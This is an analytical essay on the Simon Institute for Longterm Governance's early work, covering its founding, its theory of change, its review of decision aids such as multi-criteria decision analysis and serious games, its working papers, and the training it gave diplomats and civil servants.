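# The Simon Institute's early work on improving institutional decision-making

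## Why did the founders start with how institutions decide?

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva. Its staff research international AI governance and teach diplomats and civil servants about the most advanced AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert launched it in March 2021 with a wider purpose, which was to make the multilateral system better at reducing global catastrophic risks. That system consists of the UN and the other bodies through which states act together, and the risks are those of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Many groups already supplied officials with findings about these risks, so Stauffer and Seifert at first proposed to help officials handle the information they had and make better decisions together.

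The idea came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, with its own funders, online forum and local groups. Its members sort their work into cause areas. One of these, improving institutional decision-making (IIDM), aims to help governments and other powerful bodies make better decisions on any subject. Stauffer and Seifert were also longtermists, meaning they regarded improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. Their first plan had to serve both aims, although improving decisions in general and getting more attention for the far future do not always call for the same work.

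### The case for IIDM

Jess Whittlestone made the case for the cause area in 2017, in a profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the movement that advises people on careers. 80,000 Hours' announcement of the profile, *New problem profile* (2017), opens with the invasion of Iraq. US intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, but it could as easily have meant 80% or 70%, which would have had very different practical implications. The announcement also gives a rival account, in which the government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped the intelligence. The two accounts call for different remedies, because clearer probabilities might have helped if policymakers misread the estimate but would have done little if they had already made up their minds.

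The general argument does not depend on Iraq. Most people who want to do good pick a problem and work on it. Someone who makes an important institution better at solving problems helps with every problem it handles, including ones nobody has noticed yet. In *Improving institutional decision making*, a talk at a London conference that year, Whittlestone pointed to explicit forecasts and calibration training as remedies. In calibration training, people practise matching their confidence to how often they turn out to be right.

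Interest then grew informally for three years. Ian David Moss, a consultant to foundations and government agencies, started a Facebook group that reached nearly 900 members, and in December 2020 Moss, Clayton and Green announced a volunteer working group to define the area and give it a research programme. They took six components of a good decision from decision professionals: a clear frame, explicit goals and values, a range of options, relevant information, sound reasoning, and commitment to carry the decision out. Their working definition of IIDM was raising both the technical quality and the "EA alignment" of the most important decisions that the most important institutions make. Moss added that in two decades inside mission-driven organisations he had seen formal roles and training for strategy, operations and evaluation, but almost nothing comparable for decision-making, which is part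 of all three. The group became the Effective Institutions Project in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Effective Institutions Project (EIP)*.

Stauffer and Seifert were close to this effort. Both commented on a draft of the December announcement. Moss and his co-authors also listed Stauffer's employer, the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, among organisations with strong EA roots that did IIDM-related work.

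80,000 Hours has since become more hesitant. Its profile *Improving decision making in key institutions*, which adapts much of Whittlestone's text, still lists the area as potentially among the most important to work on. But the people 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about what to focus on, and it is unclear how readily bureaucracies would adopt better methods. 80,000 Hours also argues in the profile that someone who thinks one problem is far more urgent than the rest should usually work on that problem, because a general technique may never be applied to it. The exception is a problem whose solutions nobody can implement until decision-making improves. Stauffer and Seifert had particular problems in mind, so their Geneva plan made sense only if catastrophic risk fell under this exception.

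### From EA Geneva to the institute

The two met in 2014 as students of international relations and founded EA Geneva, a local group of the movement, in 2015. Seifert left his studies in 2016 to run and professionalise the group's projects. He also co-founded EA Switzerland and grew its annual budget to about half a million Swiss francs, according to the European Leadership Network's *Konrad Seifert*. Stauffer later studied computational mathematics at Johns Hopkins University, according to his profile on Manifund, a funding platform. He did forecasting research in Geneva and advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the use of evidence in policy.

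From about 2018, the founders led a working group at EA Geneva on "understanding and improving policymaking". In *How to guard the guardians themselves*, a 2020 conference talk, Stauffer said the group had begun by asking how effective altruists might improve policy and what improving it would mean. The work was meant to lead to a book on policymaking from a longtermist perspective, with five chapters covering why political institutions matter and are short-termist, how policy forms, how to engage with it, how to support decisions, and what to research next. Stauffer called the chapter on decisions the most "cause-neutral" of the five. The founders later set the book aside in favour of a series of working papers, and the institute's first line of work came from the chapter on decisions.

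Two findings from that period explain the choice. First, Stauffer treated policymaking as a social network, which the founders call a policy network, where policy emerges from interactions among officials, diplomats, academics, lobbyists and others. Second, people in these networks already have too much information, and Stauffer argued that "bombarding" them with more, even when it is accurate, will not necessarily produce better decisions. They lack help with information processing, which means selecting information, interpreting it and turning it into a decision. In about 30 interviews with technical officers, diplomats and policymakers, many told him that everyone knew better decision processes were needed but no one had time to work on them. Some diplomats disagreed. They thought policymaking was too complex for anyone to control and relied on networking instead, a view Stauffer found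 a bit cynical. The interviews are decent evidence that officials felt a need for better processes. The pair's 2020 review of decision aids took up the separate question of whether any particular tool would meet that need.

The emphasis on processing also explains the institute's name. Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was a political scientist, psychologist, economist and computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 1975 and the Nobel Prize in Economics in 1978. His idea of bounded rationality is that people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they cannot weigh every option as a textbook decision-maker would. If capacity is the bottleneck, another report on pandemic risk mostly adds to the information people already struggle to process. An early fundraising page, EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, says that most think tanks supply information, while the institute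 helps policy networks process an overload of it. The founders also chose a board that fits this emphasis. Its six members included Ralph Hertwig, who directed a Max Planck centre on adaptive rationality, and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, who led research in a university department of decision analytics and risk.

The founders themselves placed the institute within improving institutional decision-making (IIDM). When a forum user asked for effective charities in IIDM, Seifert proposed the institute, disclosed that he had co-founded it, and said that it was too new for anyone to know how effective it was. *Improving institutional decision-making*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, also lists the launch announcement.

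The founders avoided EA branding when dealing with policymakers. Their launch announcement, *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021), gave three reasons: risk to reputation, the danger of politicisation, and possible conflict with other EA activities. The founders did keep a longtermist label. They argued that concern for future generations was already respectable in policy circles, and that a name stating their values would help them find allies and discourage them from drifting into unrelated projects. They were open about their connection to EA, explaining all this on a public forum and taking their first donations through EA Geneva.

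### The 2021 theory of change

A theory of change is a chain of reasoning from what an organisation does to the good it hopes to bring about. Stauffer and Seifert set theirs out in five steps, starting from the goal:

1. The final aim is the long-term flourishing of civilisation.
2. To get there, humanity must anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks and build systems resilient enough to survive shocks.
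3. Policymaking in governments and international organisations is the most influential way in which people deliberately coordinate around values, so it can serve the second step.
4. Policymaking needs at least four improvements. Dominant narratives should include future generations. Institutions should take those generations' interests into account. Policy agendas should cover tail risks, meaning unlikely but extreme events, and the ways they interact. And decision-making itself should get better.
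5. The institute works on decision-making, in order to build the capacity for the other three improvements.

"Better decision-making" itself had five parts. The first was to base decisions more firmly on ethics, and the second was to use more scientific evidence and sounder reasoning. The other three were for policymakers to learn to navigate complex systems and understand tail risks, to decide well under uncertainty and urgency, and to deal more productively with groupthink and diverging preferences. Any course for senior managers could teach the last four, but the first concerns the purpose of decisions.

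The founders chose the fourth improvement as a way to start working with policymakers, not because they ranked it above the others. Consensus in policymaking builds gradually through argument and contact, so an outsider who works closely with officials learns what they need and earns their trust. Seifert added a tactical reason in the discussion under the announcement, calling help with the decision process a "middle way" that gave the institute something tangible to offer, drew on an existing body of knowledge, avoided conflicts of interest, and left the founders free to settle on more specific proposals later.

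The weakest link, I would argue on the founders' behalf as much as against them, is the fifth step.

Officials who reason better may not care more about people born in 2200, and a ministry could use every tool on offer to pursue this year's interests more skilfully. Stauffer and Seifert briefly asserted the link between better reasoning and concern for future people, and promised a working paper with the details.

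The founders had more concrete reasons for working in Geneva and with the UN. Reducing catastrophic risk benefits every country and every later generation, so each country has an incentive to leave the work to others, and many of the risks arise between countries. Existing longtermist policy groups worked on national policy in the US and Britain, and a little in the EU, where worries about national security seemed to constrain them. Almost every government has a mission in Geneva, so a small organisation there could reach many governments at once. By the founders' count, more people attend policy events in the city each year than the 300,000 who live there, and local foundations hold some $17 billion that outsiders can hardly access. The founders had also lived in Geneva since 2014 and had contacts there.

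### Better process or more influence?

The term IIDM covers two activities that are easy to confuse. A commenter on the EA Forum distinguished them in reply to a post that offered models for influencing policy. The first is improving an institution's decision-making processes and systems of accountability so that it makes better decisions in general. The second is influencing a particular decision, usually called lobbying or campaigning. The commenter thought the value lay in the first, though skill at the second might help someone achieve it.

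The institute's plan fell on both sides of this distinction. Training officials to handle evidence, uncertainty and disagreement is process work, and Stauffer and Seifert said they had no plans to make policy recommendations or run advocacy campaigns in the foreseeable future. Yet they also aimed to "embed concern for future generations" in the incentives and decisions of international bodies, and they wanted the UN agenda after 2030 to cover catastrophic risks beyond climate change. Their signs of success included policymakers using the institute's tools and understanding longtermism better. Stauffer said in 2020 that a planned simulation game on biological risks was also meant to sensitise players to how probable and severe such risks are, which is not lobbying for a bill but goes beyond neutral training in decision-making.

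There is a respectable defence of the mixture. Rethink Priorities' *Disentangling improving institutional decision making*, which Lizka Vaintrob wrote in 2021, separates value-neutral work, such as developing decision tools for anyone to use, from value-oriented work, which either improves an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good. Vaintrob sketches the benefit of an institution as a product:

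benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Making an institution more competent does harm if its aims are harmful. A company bent on opening giant factory farms, for example, becomes worse for the world as it becomes more competent. *Improving institutional decision making*, the Effective Institutions Project's August 2021 framework, similarly cautions against technical improvements that benefit an institution and harm everyone else. By this reasoning, Stauffer and Seifert were right to care about aims as well as methods, and the UN, with its public mandate, was a safer place than most to raise competence.

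This defence is open to an objection, however. In a 2021 survey on the scope of IIDM, a large majority of the 43 people who commented on the working definition disliked the phrase about alignment with effective altruism. The most common concern was that it might put outsiders off, and several respondents thought such work should serve an institution's own preferences. A diplomat who accepts help with group decisions might reasonably object to being given a case for longtermism as well. Probably the best answer the founders had was that they at least disclosed this interest in the institute's name.

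### Should advocacy come first?

Michael Aird, who had commented on a draft of the launch announcement, questioned the order of work. Stauffer and Seifert had written that they would start small because public attention can easily backfire on an organisation without enough capacity. Aird replied that they had left out a middle option between building capacity and campaigning in public, which was to take specific recommendations quietly to the few policymakers who matter. Aird thought this might work especially well for cheap, technical policies that get little public attention, and said that groups such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge seemed to be doing it already. Aird added that some opportunities might close soon, but did not find that a good reason to rush.

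Seifert accepted much of this. He wrote that building capacity included targeted advocacy, because it shows an organisation who its allies are and lets it test ideas on a small scale. For the time being, the institute would keep to the general message that the long-term future matters much more than policymakers allow for and that they neglect catastrophic risks. He opposed haste because longtermists did not yet have finished policy designs ready to push through, and because established actors do not listen to a newcomer that has yet to "stand the test of time". He would hurry only if a design was ready or the institute was already working directly with the policymakers concerned.

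Aird had also asked for historical evidence. Seifert cited research, mostly on the US, which found that an advocacy campaign's success does not correlate with its budget but does correlate with the advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions. This evidence favours working from inside institutions, but it does not show that capacity has to come before recommendations, since advocates may well gain their connections by advocating. Aird called it a small update. When Aird suggested that public pressure had made action on climate change and civil rights possible, Seifert answered that such pressure creates "windows of implementation" in which politicians choose whatever looks best at that moment, so it helps only once good proposals exist.

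The disagreement was mostly about timing. Seifert expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later, with the reassessment of the UN's 2030 agenda as one possible milestone. But he and Stauffer had given themselves only 24 months to show the first signs of impact.

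## Which decision aids did their research favour?

The founders' review compared four decision aids and favoured multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) and serious games. MCDA is a family of formal methods for scoring options against several weighted criteria. Serious games are simulations that people play to learn or to practise decisions. The review rated nudging and team diversity poorly, although both were popular. Stauffer presented the results as preliminary in his 2020 conference talk. The institute's first offerings to officials matched these preferences and included a tabletop exercise on pandemics.

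### How the review compared them

The review started from the founders' premise that officials need help processing information more than they need more of it. The founders found a vast literature on supplying better evidence and predictions, including systematic reviews of how to do it well. They also found plenty of research on information processing, but no review that compared strategies for groups in policy settings, so they did one themselves.

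They focused on policy teams, small groups that have to make sense of a problem and design a policy for it. They identified 12 strategies from the literature and their 30 interviews, then narrowed these to four. They found 194 references and reviewed 111, split roughly equally among the four strategies. Stauffer called the review "quasi-systematic". In a systematic review, researchers search for and select studies using a protocol fixed in advance.

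The founders scored each strategy on fourteen yes-or-no variables, because the literature was too imprecise for a finer scale. Some of these covered the strategy's effects, meaning whether it contributed to things that tend to make groups decide better, such as facilitation, cohesion, participation and a clear process. The others covered its fit, meaning whether it suited the conditions of political work, which include uncertainty about facts and values, shortage of time, and feedback that arrives slowly if at all. Four more variables measured the strength of the evidence by its size, quality, consistency and context, where context meant how closely the studies' settings resembled politics.

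All four strategies came out "medium" on strength of evidence, for quite different reasons.

| Strategy | Quality of studies | Consistency of results | Political relevance of studies | Expected impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCDA | Low | Good | Good | High |
| Serious games | Weak | Fair | High | High |
| Nudging | High | Poor | None | Low |
| Team diversity | Low | Very poor | Rare | Low |

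The best experiments, in other words, concerned one of the strategies that the founders rejected.

### Scoring options against several criteria

Stauffer introduced MCDA through cost-benefit analysis, which he treated as a version of MCDA with only two criteria. MCDA allows many more. A team defines the context and the problem, chooses the criteria a good solution should meet, lists the options, and assesses each option against every criterion, using numbers where it has them and judgement where it does not. The method appealed to Stauffer because it makes the many judgement calls in policymaking explicit to everyone involved.

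An invented example shows both the use of this and the catch. Suppose a health ministry can afford either a stockpile of medical supplies or a better system of disease surveillance. Its officials score each from 0 to 10 on lives protected, speed and feasibility. The stockpile gets 5, 9 and 8; surveillance gets 8, 6 and 6. The officials then decide how much each criterion counts. If they give lives protected a weight of 0.5, speed 0.3 and feasibility 0.2, the totals are:

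- Stockpile: (0.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 8) = 6.8
- Surveillance: (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 6) = 7.0

Surveillance wins narrowly. Now suppose that a colleague who has lived through a slow emergency response persuades the others to weight lives and speed equally, at 0.4 each:

- Stockpile: (0.4 × 5) + (0.4 × 9) + (0.2 × 8) = 7.2
- Surveillance: (0.4 × 8) + (0.4 × 6) + (0.2 × 6) = 6.8

The stockpile now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about what either project would do. With the weight on feasibility held at 0.2, the ranking reverses when the weight on lives falls below about 0.47. Few committees could say whether they meant 0.5 or 0.45, so it is sensible to treat the two projects as close and the choice as depending on how much speed matters. Without numbers, a committee could easily have missed this.

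The ranking also depends on the rule for combining the scores. A cautious ministry might rank each option by its worst score, because a project can fail through a single serious weakness. The stockpile's worst score is 5 and surveillance's is 6, so surveillance wins under this rule whatever the weights. A weighted sum with equal weights for lives and speed would favour the stockpile instead. Counting the criteria on which each option leads would also favour the stockpile, which is ahead on two of the three.

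Stauffer acknowledged this problem as one of the main limitations of MCDA, which includes more than 60 methods. These can give different results, and a team needs to know a lot to choose among them. A team that already wants the stockpile can also look for weights that rank it first, though it has to write those weights down where others can challenge them.

MCDA counts the interests of future people only if someone proposes them as a criterion and the others agree to give them weight, so it also does not ensure that better reasoning leads to concern for future people.

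Stauffer thought that civil servants and technical officers could use a quick form of MCDA. He was less sure about politicians, who often struggle because they interpret the same problem in different ways. For them, he suggested sharing more information and bringing their framings closer together. This advice is plausible, but it is slightly at odds with the review's starting idea that people in politics already have too much information.

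### Practising decisions in a game

The term "serious game" covers almost any game with an educational purpose, including video games and card games. The founders looked at games in which people work through a simulated scenario together in a room. Players make a decision, see the consequences, and try something else. Stauffer stressed the benefit of a shorter feedback loop. An official who helps write a rule on laboratory safety may wait years to learn whether it worked, and may have changed jobs by then, while a player learns the simulated result the same afternoon. Players also practise explaining complicated problems to one another, which is a large part of policy teams' work.

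However, the quick feedback comes from the game's designer, not from real events. If a scenario penalises delay and rewards data sharing, players will learn to act fast and share data, whether or not those are the right lessons for the next outbreak. People trust flight simulators because engineers can check them against real aircraft. Nobody can check a game about an engineered pandemic in the same way, because no such pandemic has occurred. This limits what players can learn about the subject the founders cared about most, even from an excellent game. A team may still learn how its members behave under pressure.

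When Stauffer pitched this kind of training inside the United Nations, officials said it sounded relevant and asked what evidence there was for it. They became very interested once he explained MCDA, because it has been used for decades. Long use shows that organisations find a method workable, but it is weaker evidence that the method improves their decisions, since organisations keep many procedures for other reasons.

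### Why nudging and diversity did badly

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as making the healthier meal the default in a canteen. Researchers have tested nudges in good experiments, but the results were inconsistent, and none of the studies in the review concerned political decisions. Stauffer said nudges seem most useful for simple choices about passwords, food or household energy, but officials negotiating a treaty rarely face choices like these.

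The evidence on diversity had a different problem. Researchers use the word for differences in background, seniority or ethnicity, among other things, without making clear which they mean, so the findings support few firm conclusions. Most of the studies looked at companies and other organisations, and most of the benefits they reported were for innovation. A mixed team may well come up with more new ideas, but the studies offered little evidence on whether it also handles policy disputes better.

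Nudging's low score reflects missing research as much as bad results. Stauffer said nudging ranked very low because none of the literature on it dealt with political decisions. But a lack of political studies only makes an aid's impact in politics uncertain; it doesn't show that the impact is small. The review already accounted for this uncertainty in its measure of evidence strength, which included context as one of four variables. The founders let it lower expected impact as well, which probably made the gap between the two pairs look wider than the evidence warranted.

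### How far to trust the ranking

Stauffer acknowledged that the review rested mostly on references "of low to mediocre quality", and he asked for more careful experiments before anyone attempted a better synthesis. Weak evidence is common in neighbouring fields. Campbell and Moore (2018), in *Less than 5% of papers on the use of research in health*, reported on a rapid review of how health policymakers use research and found that very few of the studies had tested whether an intervention worked. The few that had tested one supported fairly modest measures, such as tailoring findings to the policymakers who will read them, holding interactive seminars, and building an organisation's capacity to use research.

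The founders also had to invent their scoring method, because they found no earlier work that compared such different strategies on the same measures. Their yes-or-no scores cannot distinguish a large effect from a slight one, so an aid that helps a little in six ways ranks above one that helps greatly in one way. The list of effects also favoured some candidates, because MCDA is a structured group process and so scores for clear process and participation almost by definition, while a nudge works on one person's choice and could hardly score for either. Scoring four options against a list of criteria is itself a simple form of MCDA, so the caution about weights and methods applies to the founders' ranking as much as to the ministry's.

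A more serious limitation is that the scores measure only whether a strategy promotes conditions that usually go with good group decisions, not whether the decisions were better or whether anyone outside the group benefited. Stauffer acknowledged that "We don't know whether MCDA leads to helping more people to a greater extent." The review did not test the link between using these strategies and helping people, which matters most for a training programme meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

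He also conceded that the four strategies are only loosely related to information processing. They change how a group works together, not how its members perceive and use what they read. Teaching MCDA also gives busy officials one more thing to learn. The review therefore gives less support to the founders' premise than its framing suggests. Even if officials are overloaded and MCDA is useful, its usefulness may have little to do with their overload.

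The research has two further, less serious limits. It covered only four of the many strategies an institution might try, and the founders scored each one separately, although a team could combine strategies by running an MCDA inside a serious game or making the game's teams more diverse.

MCDA and serious games were still a reasonable starting point for two people with little money, since researchers had at least studied these methods in government. The review justified trying the aids and measuring the results, but not telling officials that the aids work. The Simon Institute's *A Very Short Guide to Decision-making on Wicked Problems* (2021) made a stronger claim, calling its six steps for weighing competing goals "well-established" as a help to decision-making.

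### The unfinished book

The review began as a chapter of the founders' planned book. They had been working on it for about 18 months when Stauffer gave his talk, and he expected a full manuscript of about 50,000 words by the end of that summer and publication by early 2021. In *Call for feedback and input on longterm policy book proposal*, Stauffer and Seifert (2020) described the book as a field guide and asked the effective altruism community for criticism.

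A commenter who had promoted long-term policymaking in the UK Parliament rated the book's value to policymakers as "medium-low". They thought the chapters on how policy works covered what a practitioner would already know, and that most of the chapter on decision aids seemed to be for academics. They also thought a good summary of the research on policy change could be very useful, and urged the founders to develop the idea further.

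Stauffer and Seifert replaced the book with working papers, which they expected to make their past work more useful and quicker to revise. They listed five papers on foundations, which broadly followed the book's chapters, and three on decision support, including one on the evidence for group decision aids. By spring 2022, three papers had been submitted to academic journals and one had been accepted.

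The Simon Institute submitted its review of decision aids, *Strengthening Decisions in Policymaking: A Rapid Review of the Evidence on Four Strategies*, to *Government Information Quarterly*, which rejected it. The institute listed the rejection in an update on its first year without giving the journal's reasons. The rejection left the institute's main evidence for its choice of tools without the backing of peer review, though it does not prove the findings wrong, since journals turn down sound work for many reasons. The institute had also finished a protocol for a systematic review of decision-making about existential risk, which could have strengthened the evidence on the subject. By then, though, it had decided not to make research its main focus, because research took time away from working with policymakers.

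### Do institutions match the problem?

The second paper, *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, moved from how officials decide to what their institutions are able to decide about. It introduced "long-term institutional fit" as a way to find where current institutions need improvement, and divided fit into four dimensions. The idea is easiest to grasp through examples, which here are only illustrations:

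- Spatial fit is poor when a problem crosses borders and the body in charge of it cannot, as with a national health ministry in a pandemic.
- Temporal fit is poor when an institution plans over a few years for a danger that builds up over decades.
- Functional fit is poor when the parts of a problem are connected but the offices that deal with them are not.
- Representational fit is poor when the people whom a decision affects have no voice in it. Future generations are the extreme case.

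The framework addresses problems that decision aids do not. A ministry with excellent methods will still neglect a risk outside its mandate, and training does not change the mandate. However, the four dimensions help a reformer diagnose misfits, not decide which one matters most or what to do when fixing one makes another worse, as when a global body gains reach but loses touch with the people it represents.

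The journal *Futures* rejected the paper. According to the Simon Institute, the reviewers' comments were valuable, a revision was under way, and practitioners and academics had shown great interest in the working paper. The institute was also discussing the practical side of the framework with the Swiss government.

### A model of policy networks

The published paper, *A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies* (Stauffer, Mengesha and colleagues, 2022), started from the founders' view of policymaking as a network. It reviewed how researchers had applied complexity theory to policymaking and presented its own small computer model of coevolving networks, in which people's contacts shape their opinions and their opinions shape whom they contact.

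The model contains a fixed number of simulated actors who hold opinions on a single policy problem. Some act more often than others. An actor whose turn comes can seek links to well-connected actors, adjust its links so that it has strong support in its own camp and a few contacts in the other, or try to persuade a neighbour whose opinion is already fairly close. Its chance of success rises with its political capital:

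political capital = capability × support × centrality

Capability is a fixed personal trait, support depends on the opinions of the actor's neighbours, and centrality reflects the actor's position in the network. The three are multiplied, so an actor who scores near zero on any of them has almost no influence. Support is highest when neighbours differ from the actor by about a third of the opinion scale on average. It drops to zero when they all agree with the actor completely, so an actor surrounded by allies has nobody to win over and no political capital.

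In the simulations the actors formed coalitions, and a few moved between them and held central positions for long periods. Political capital became concentrated among a few actors, but they gained it in jumps, which Stauffer and colleagues read as a sign that influence depends more on seizing opportunities than on steady effort. They also simulated a "focusing event", such as a crisis that captures everyone's attention. For 200 steps, every actor was active at every turn and would consider opinions up to 0.2 away from its own on the scale, instead of 0.1. The coalitions broke up and the actors converged on a compromise.

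Some of these results follow closely from the assumptions. The centrality formula gives the best-connected actor about twenty times the score of the worst-connected, so much of the inequality is there from the start. Actors willing to listen to a wider range of opinions also agree more easily. A real crisis may instead harden positions, but the model contains no force that could drive coalitions apart. The paper acknowledges most of this, describing the choice of some settings as "somewhat arbitrary" and saying that nobody has validated the model empirically. Its stated purpose was to turn established theories of policymaking into rules precise enough to test.

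*Complexity* accepted the paper in March 2022 after major revisions, eleven months after receiving it. The reviewers had liked its general argument but found the mathematics too basic for the journal's readers, so the team expanded the model.

The early paper that passed peer review was thus the one least useful to civil servants, and the Simon Institute said that this research was not meant to be directly useful to policymakers. The paper's model did not test MCDA, serious games or any other decision aid. Stauffer and colleagues suggested that later models could compare giving policy actors more information with helping them process it, or with changing their networks or the rules they work under. That comparison would have tested the premise of the founders' training.

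## What did they teach civil servants and diplomats?

Stauffer and Seifert set out their advice to officials in the *Very Short Guide*, published in July 2021 by the Simon Institute and Stauffer's employer, the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. They kept it short because they believed people get better at making decisions through practice, not reading, and they hoped readers would go on to take their training.

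The guide is about "wicked problems", a term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber popularized in 1973. People cannot agree on how to define a wicked problem or prove that a solution is right, and each attempt to solve it changes the situation. Closing schools in a pandemic is a fair example. One ministry sees it as a health measure and another as an education crisis, and no country can find out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Researchers published more than 100,000 academic articles on COVID-19 in 2020 alone, and officials had to act before anyone could summarize them.

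Stauffer and Seifert compare this to archery at a moving target. Archers lose the target if they aim for too long and may miss it if they hurry. They can't slow the target down, but they can learn technique. The comparison makes training look a little easier than it is, since officials rarely get feedback as quickly as archers do.

### Best solutions and worst cases

The first technique is for setting priorities. In connected systems a small change can have large effects, so a few causes often produce most of the result. For example, a few conflicts account for most casualties, and a few interactions for most COVID-19 infections. Stauffer and Seifert therefore advise people choosing among solutions to look for the few that are much better than average and check whether they are feasible. When choosing among problems, they recommend looking for worst cases, even unlikely ones, because preventing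 them "will ensure the mitigation of most possible harm".

A hypothetical example shows when the second rule works. Suppose a ministry can tackle one of two threats. The first has a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people, or 500 expected deaths. The second is a pandemic that would kill a million. If the chance of the pandemic is 1%, the expected toll is 10,000 and the ministry should prioritize the pandemic. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected toll is only 100 and the ministry should prioritize the first threat. The expected tolls are equal when the chance is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented pandemic well enough to be sure whether it is above or below 0.05%.

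Someone who favours the rule could answer that a disaster on that scale might also wreck the health services and governments that survivors would need, which a death toll does not measure. At a chance of 0.01%, each death in the pandemic would have to count as five times as bad as a death in the smaller disaster for the two threats to be equally serious. Longtermists can accept a much larger multiple if a disaster might end civilisation, because they also count the generations who would never live. But the guide contains no argument about future generations, so it omits the main premise that readers who do not already hold that view would need to reach its conclusion.

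The ministry also has to ask what its money would achieve. Suppose its budget would cut the pandemic risk by a hundredth but halve the smaller risk. Even with a 1% chance of a pandemic, the sums favour the smaller threat:

- Pandemic: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 expected deaths prevented
- Smaller threat: 500 × 0.5 = 250 expected deaths prevented

Stauffer and Seifert tell readers to combine the two rules, which would catch this mistake, but I worry that "look for the worst case" is the easier one for a busy reader to remember.

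### Biases, groups and imagined failure

Stauffer and Seifert also describe two common errors. Scope insensitivity means giving problems attention out of proportion to their size, as when an official would spend about the same to protect 2,000 people as to protect 200,000. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of picturing mass events. Confirmation bias means picking out information that supports what one already thinks, and they attribute it to time pressure and overconfidence.

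They recommend learning about these errors and remembering to correct for them. They concede that avoiding such errors is often impossible under time pressure, which is a large concession because the guide is for people who nearly always work under it. Officials who can name a bias also may not notice it in themselves during a meeting. A fair test of this kind of training would give trained and untrained officials the same unfamiliar case some weeks later, without mentioning bias, and compare their choices. In their launch announcement, the founders, Seifert and Stauffer, planned a looser evaluation that would use surveys and case studies to find out whether policymakers were using the tools. They planned to get a baseline from pilots by the end of September 2021 and then collect data for a year.

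Colleagues can catch errors that a person misses alone, but when members of a group know different things, they tend to withhold facts that would upset the emerging consensus. The result is groupthink, a false consensus that leads to worse decisions. Suppose three officials have to choose a supplier of protective masks, and all of them know that supplier A is cheaper and faster than supplier B. One of them also knows that A missed a delivery last year, another that A's masks failed a test, and the third that A depends on a single factory. They will choose A unanimously if they discuss only what they all know, but they will probably choose B if each of them shares the rest.

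The Simon Institute guide recommends full disclosure in small groups. This is good advice for a team inside one ministry, but it is harder for diplomats to follow in negotiations, because they represent governments with different interests and cannot tell the other side everything they know. Stauffer and Seifert also suggest adopting the conclusion that a set of small groups reaches, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. That works best if the groups think separately, since groups that have all read the same briefing may repeat its mistakes.

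The advice on competing goals and limited resources largely overlaps with multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the scoring method that the founders' review had favoured. The advice is for readers to list their options, compare the trade-offs between them, look for options that serve several goals at once, and fill important gaps in their knowledge.

The last technique is a quick safety check before a final decision. The reader imagines that the decision has failed completely and asks whether this would be a surprise. If not, the reader probably already knows of a weakness and can fix it, then repeat the exercise until failure would be surprising. I find this the most practical idea in the guide, because it takes a few minutes and makes it easier for a junior colleague to voice a doubt. The stopping rule is less convincing, because Stauffer and Seifert hold that nobody can remove uncertainty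 from policymaking. A reader who would be "extremely surprised by failure" on a wicked problem may well be overconfident. It is more sensible to stop when fixing the next weakness would take more effort than it is worth.

### Three courses on offer

The guide ends by advertising three training courses, on decisions under uncertainty, decisions under extreme risk, and MCDA for groups. The founders also offered to advise teams and design sessions for them. EA Funds told donors that the training was meant to give officials practice in the skills and tools of group decision-making, and an understanding of extreme risks and why reducing them matters.

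The Simon Institute delivered much less than it advertised. Its 2022 update on first-year outputs lists no session on MCDA and no course under any of the three advertised titles. The only course listed is a short one on long-term governance, at a University of Geneva summer school. The advertised course on extreme risk was probably the pandemic exercise under another name, since its link in the guide contains the words "pandemic resilience".

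The nearest thing to the course on uncertainty was an online event about complexity and information overload on 1 April 2021, which closed a four-day series by the UN Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD). According to UNRISD's *Transforming research and knowledge into progress on the Sustainable Development Goals* (2021), the event was to last two hours and teach participants about behavioural research on making decisions under such conditions. The notice lists six people, including Stauffer, an official from the European Commission's research centre and a speaker from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, which sounds more like a panel than a course. Eighty people attended, and by the institute's account they rated it either 4 or 5 out of 5. However, they had chosen to come, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone made decisions differently afterwards.

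The second session took place on 7 July 2021 at the High-Level Political Forum, where the UN reviews progress on its development goals. The institute had interviewed 28 experts to prepare a two-hour, in-person workshop on behavioural science and existential risk. Because of COVID-19, Stauffer gave a talk instead. He had 25 minutes of a 105-minute session, according to the United Nations' *Fostering Evidence-Based Decision-making for Sustainable and Just COVID Recovery* (2021). Earlier speakers covered measures of national wealth, tools for fairer economies, and satellite data.

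The published aims of Stauffer's slot were to explain what psychology and neuroscience tell us about complex decisions, introduce techniques, and point people to resources they could use straight away. The aims did not include existential risk, which was half the subject of the planned workshop. By the founders' view of how people learn, the change of format did more damage than the change of subject, because 25 minutes leaves almost no time to practise anything.

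A third event, held the same summer, came closer to the officials the founders most wanted to reach. This in-person session on long-term decisions about catastrophic biological risks took place alongside a meeting of experts under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Lalitha Sundaram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge gave the talk. COVID-19 restrictions kept attendance low, and the organisers could not use the UN's main building in Geneva.

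The announced work with the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) is harder to trace. At the launch, Seifert and Stauffer wrote that their training "is implemented together with" UNITAR, the Geneva Science-Policy Interface and the Swiss Mission. The Interface did work with the institute, co-publishing the guide and sharing both the April and the July sessions. UNITAR's satellite centre presented in the July session, but in a separate slot on a different subject, and the institute does not mention UNITAR in its first-year update. The joint training with UNITAR may have been planned but never held.

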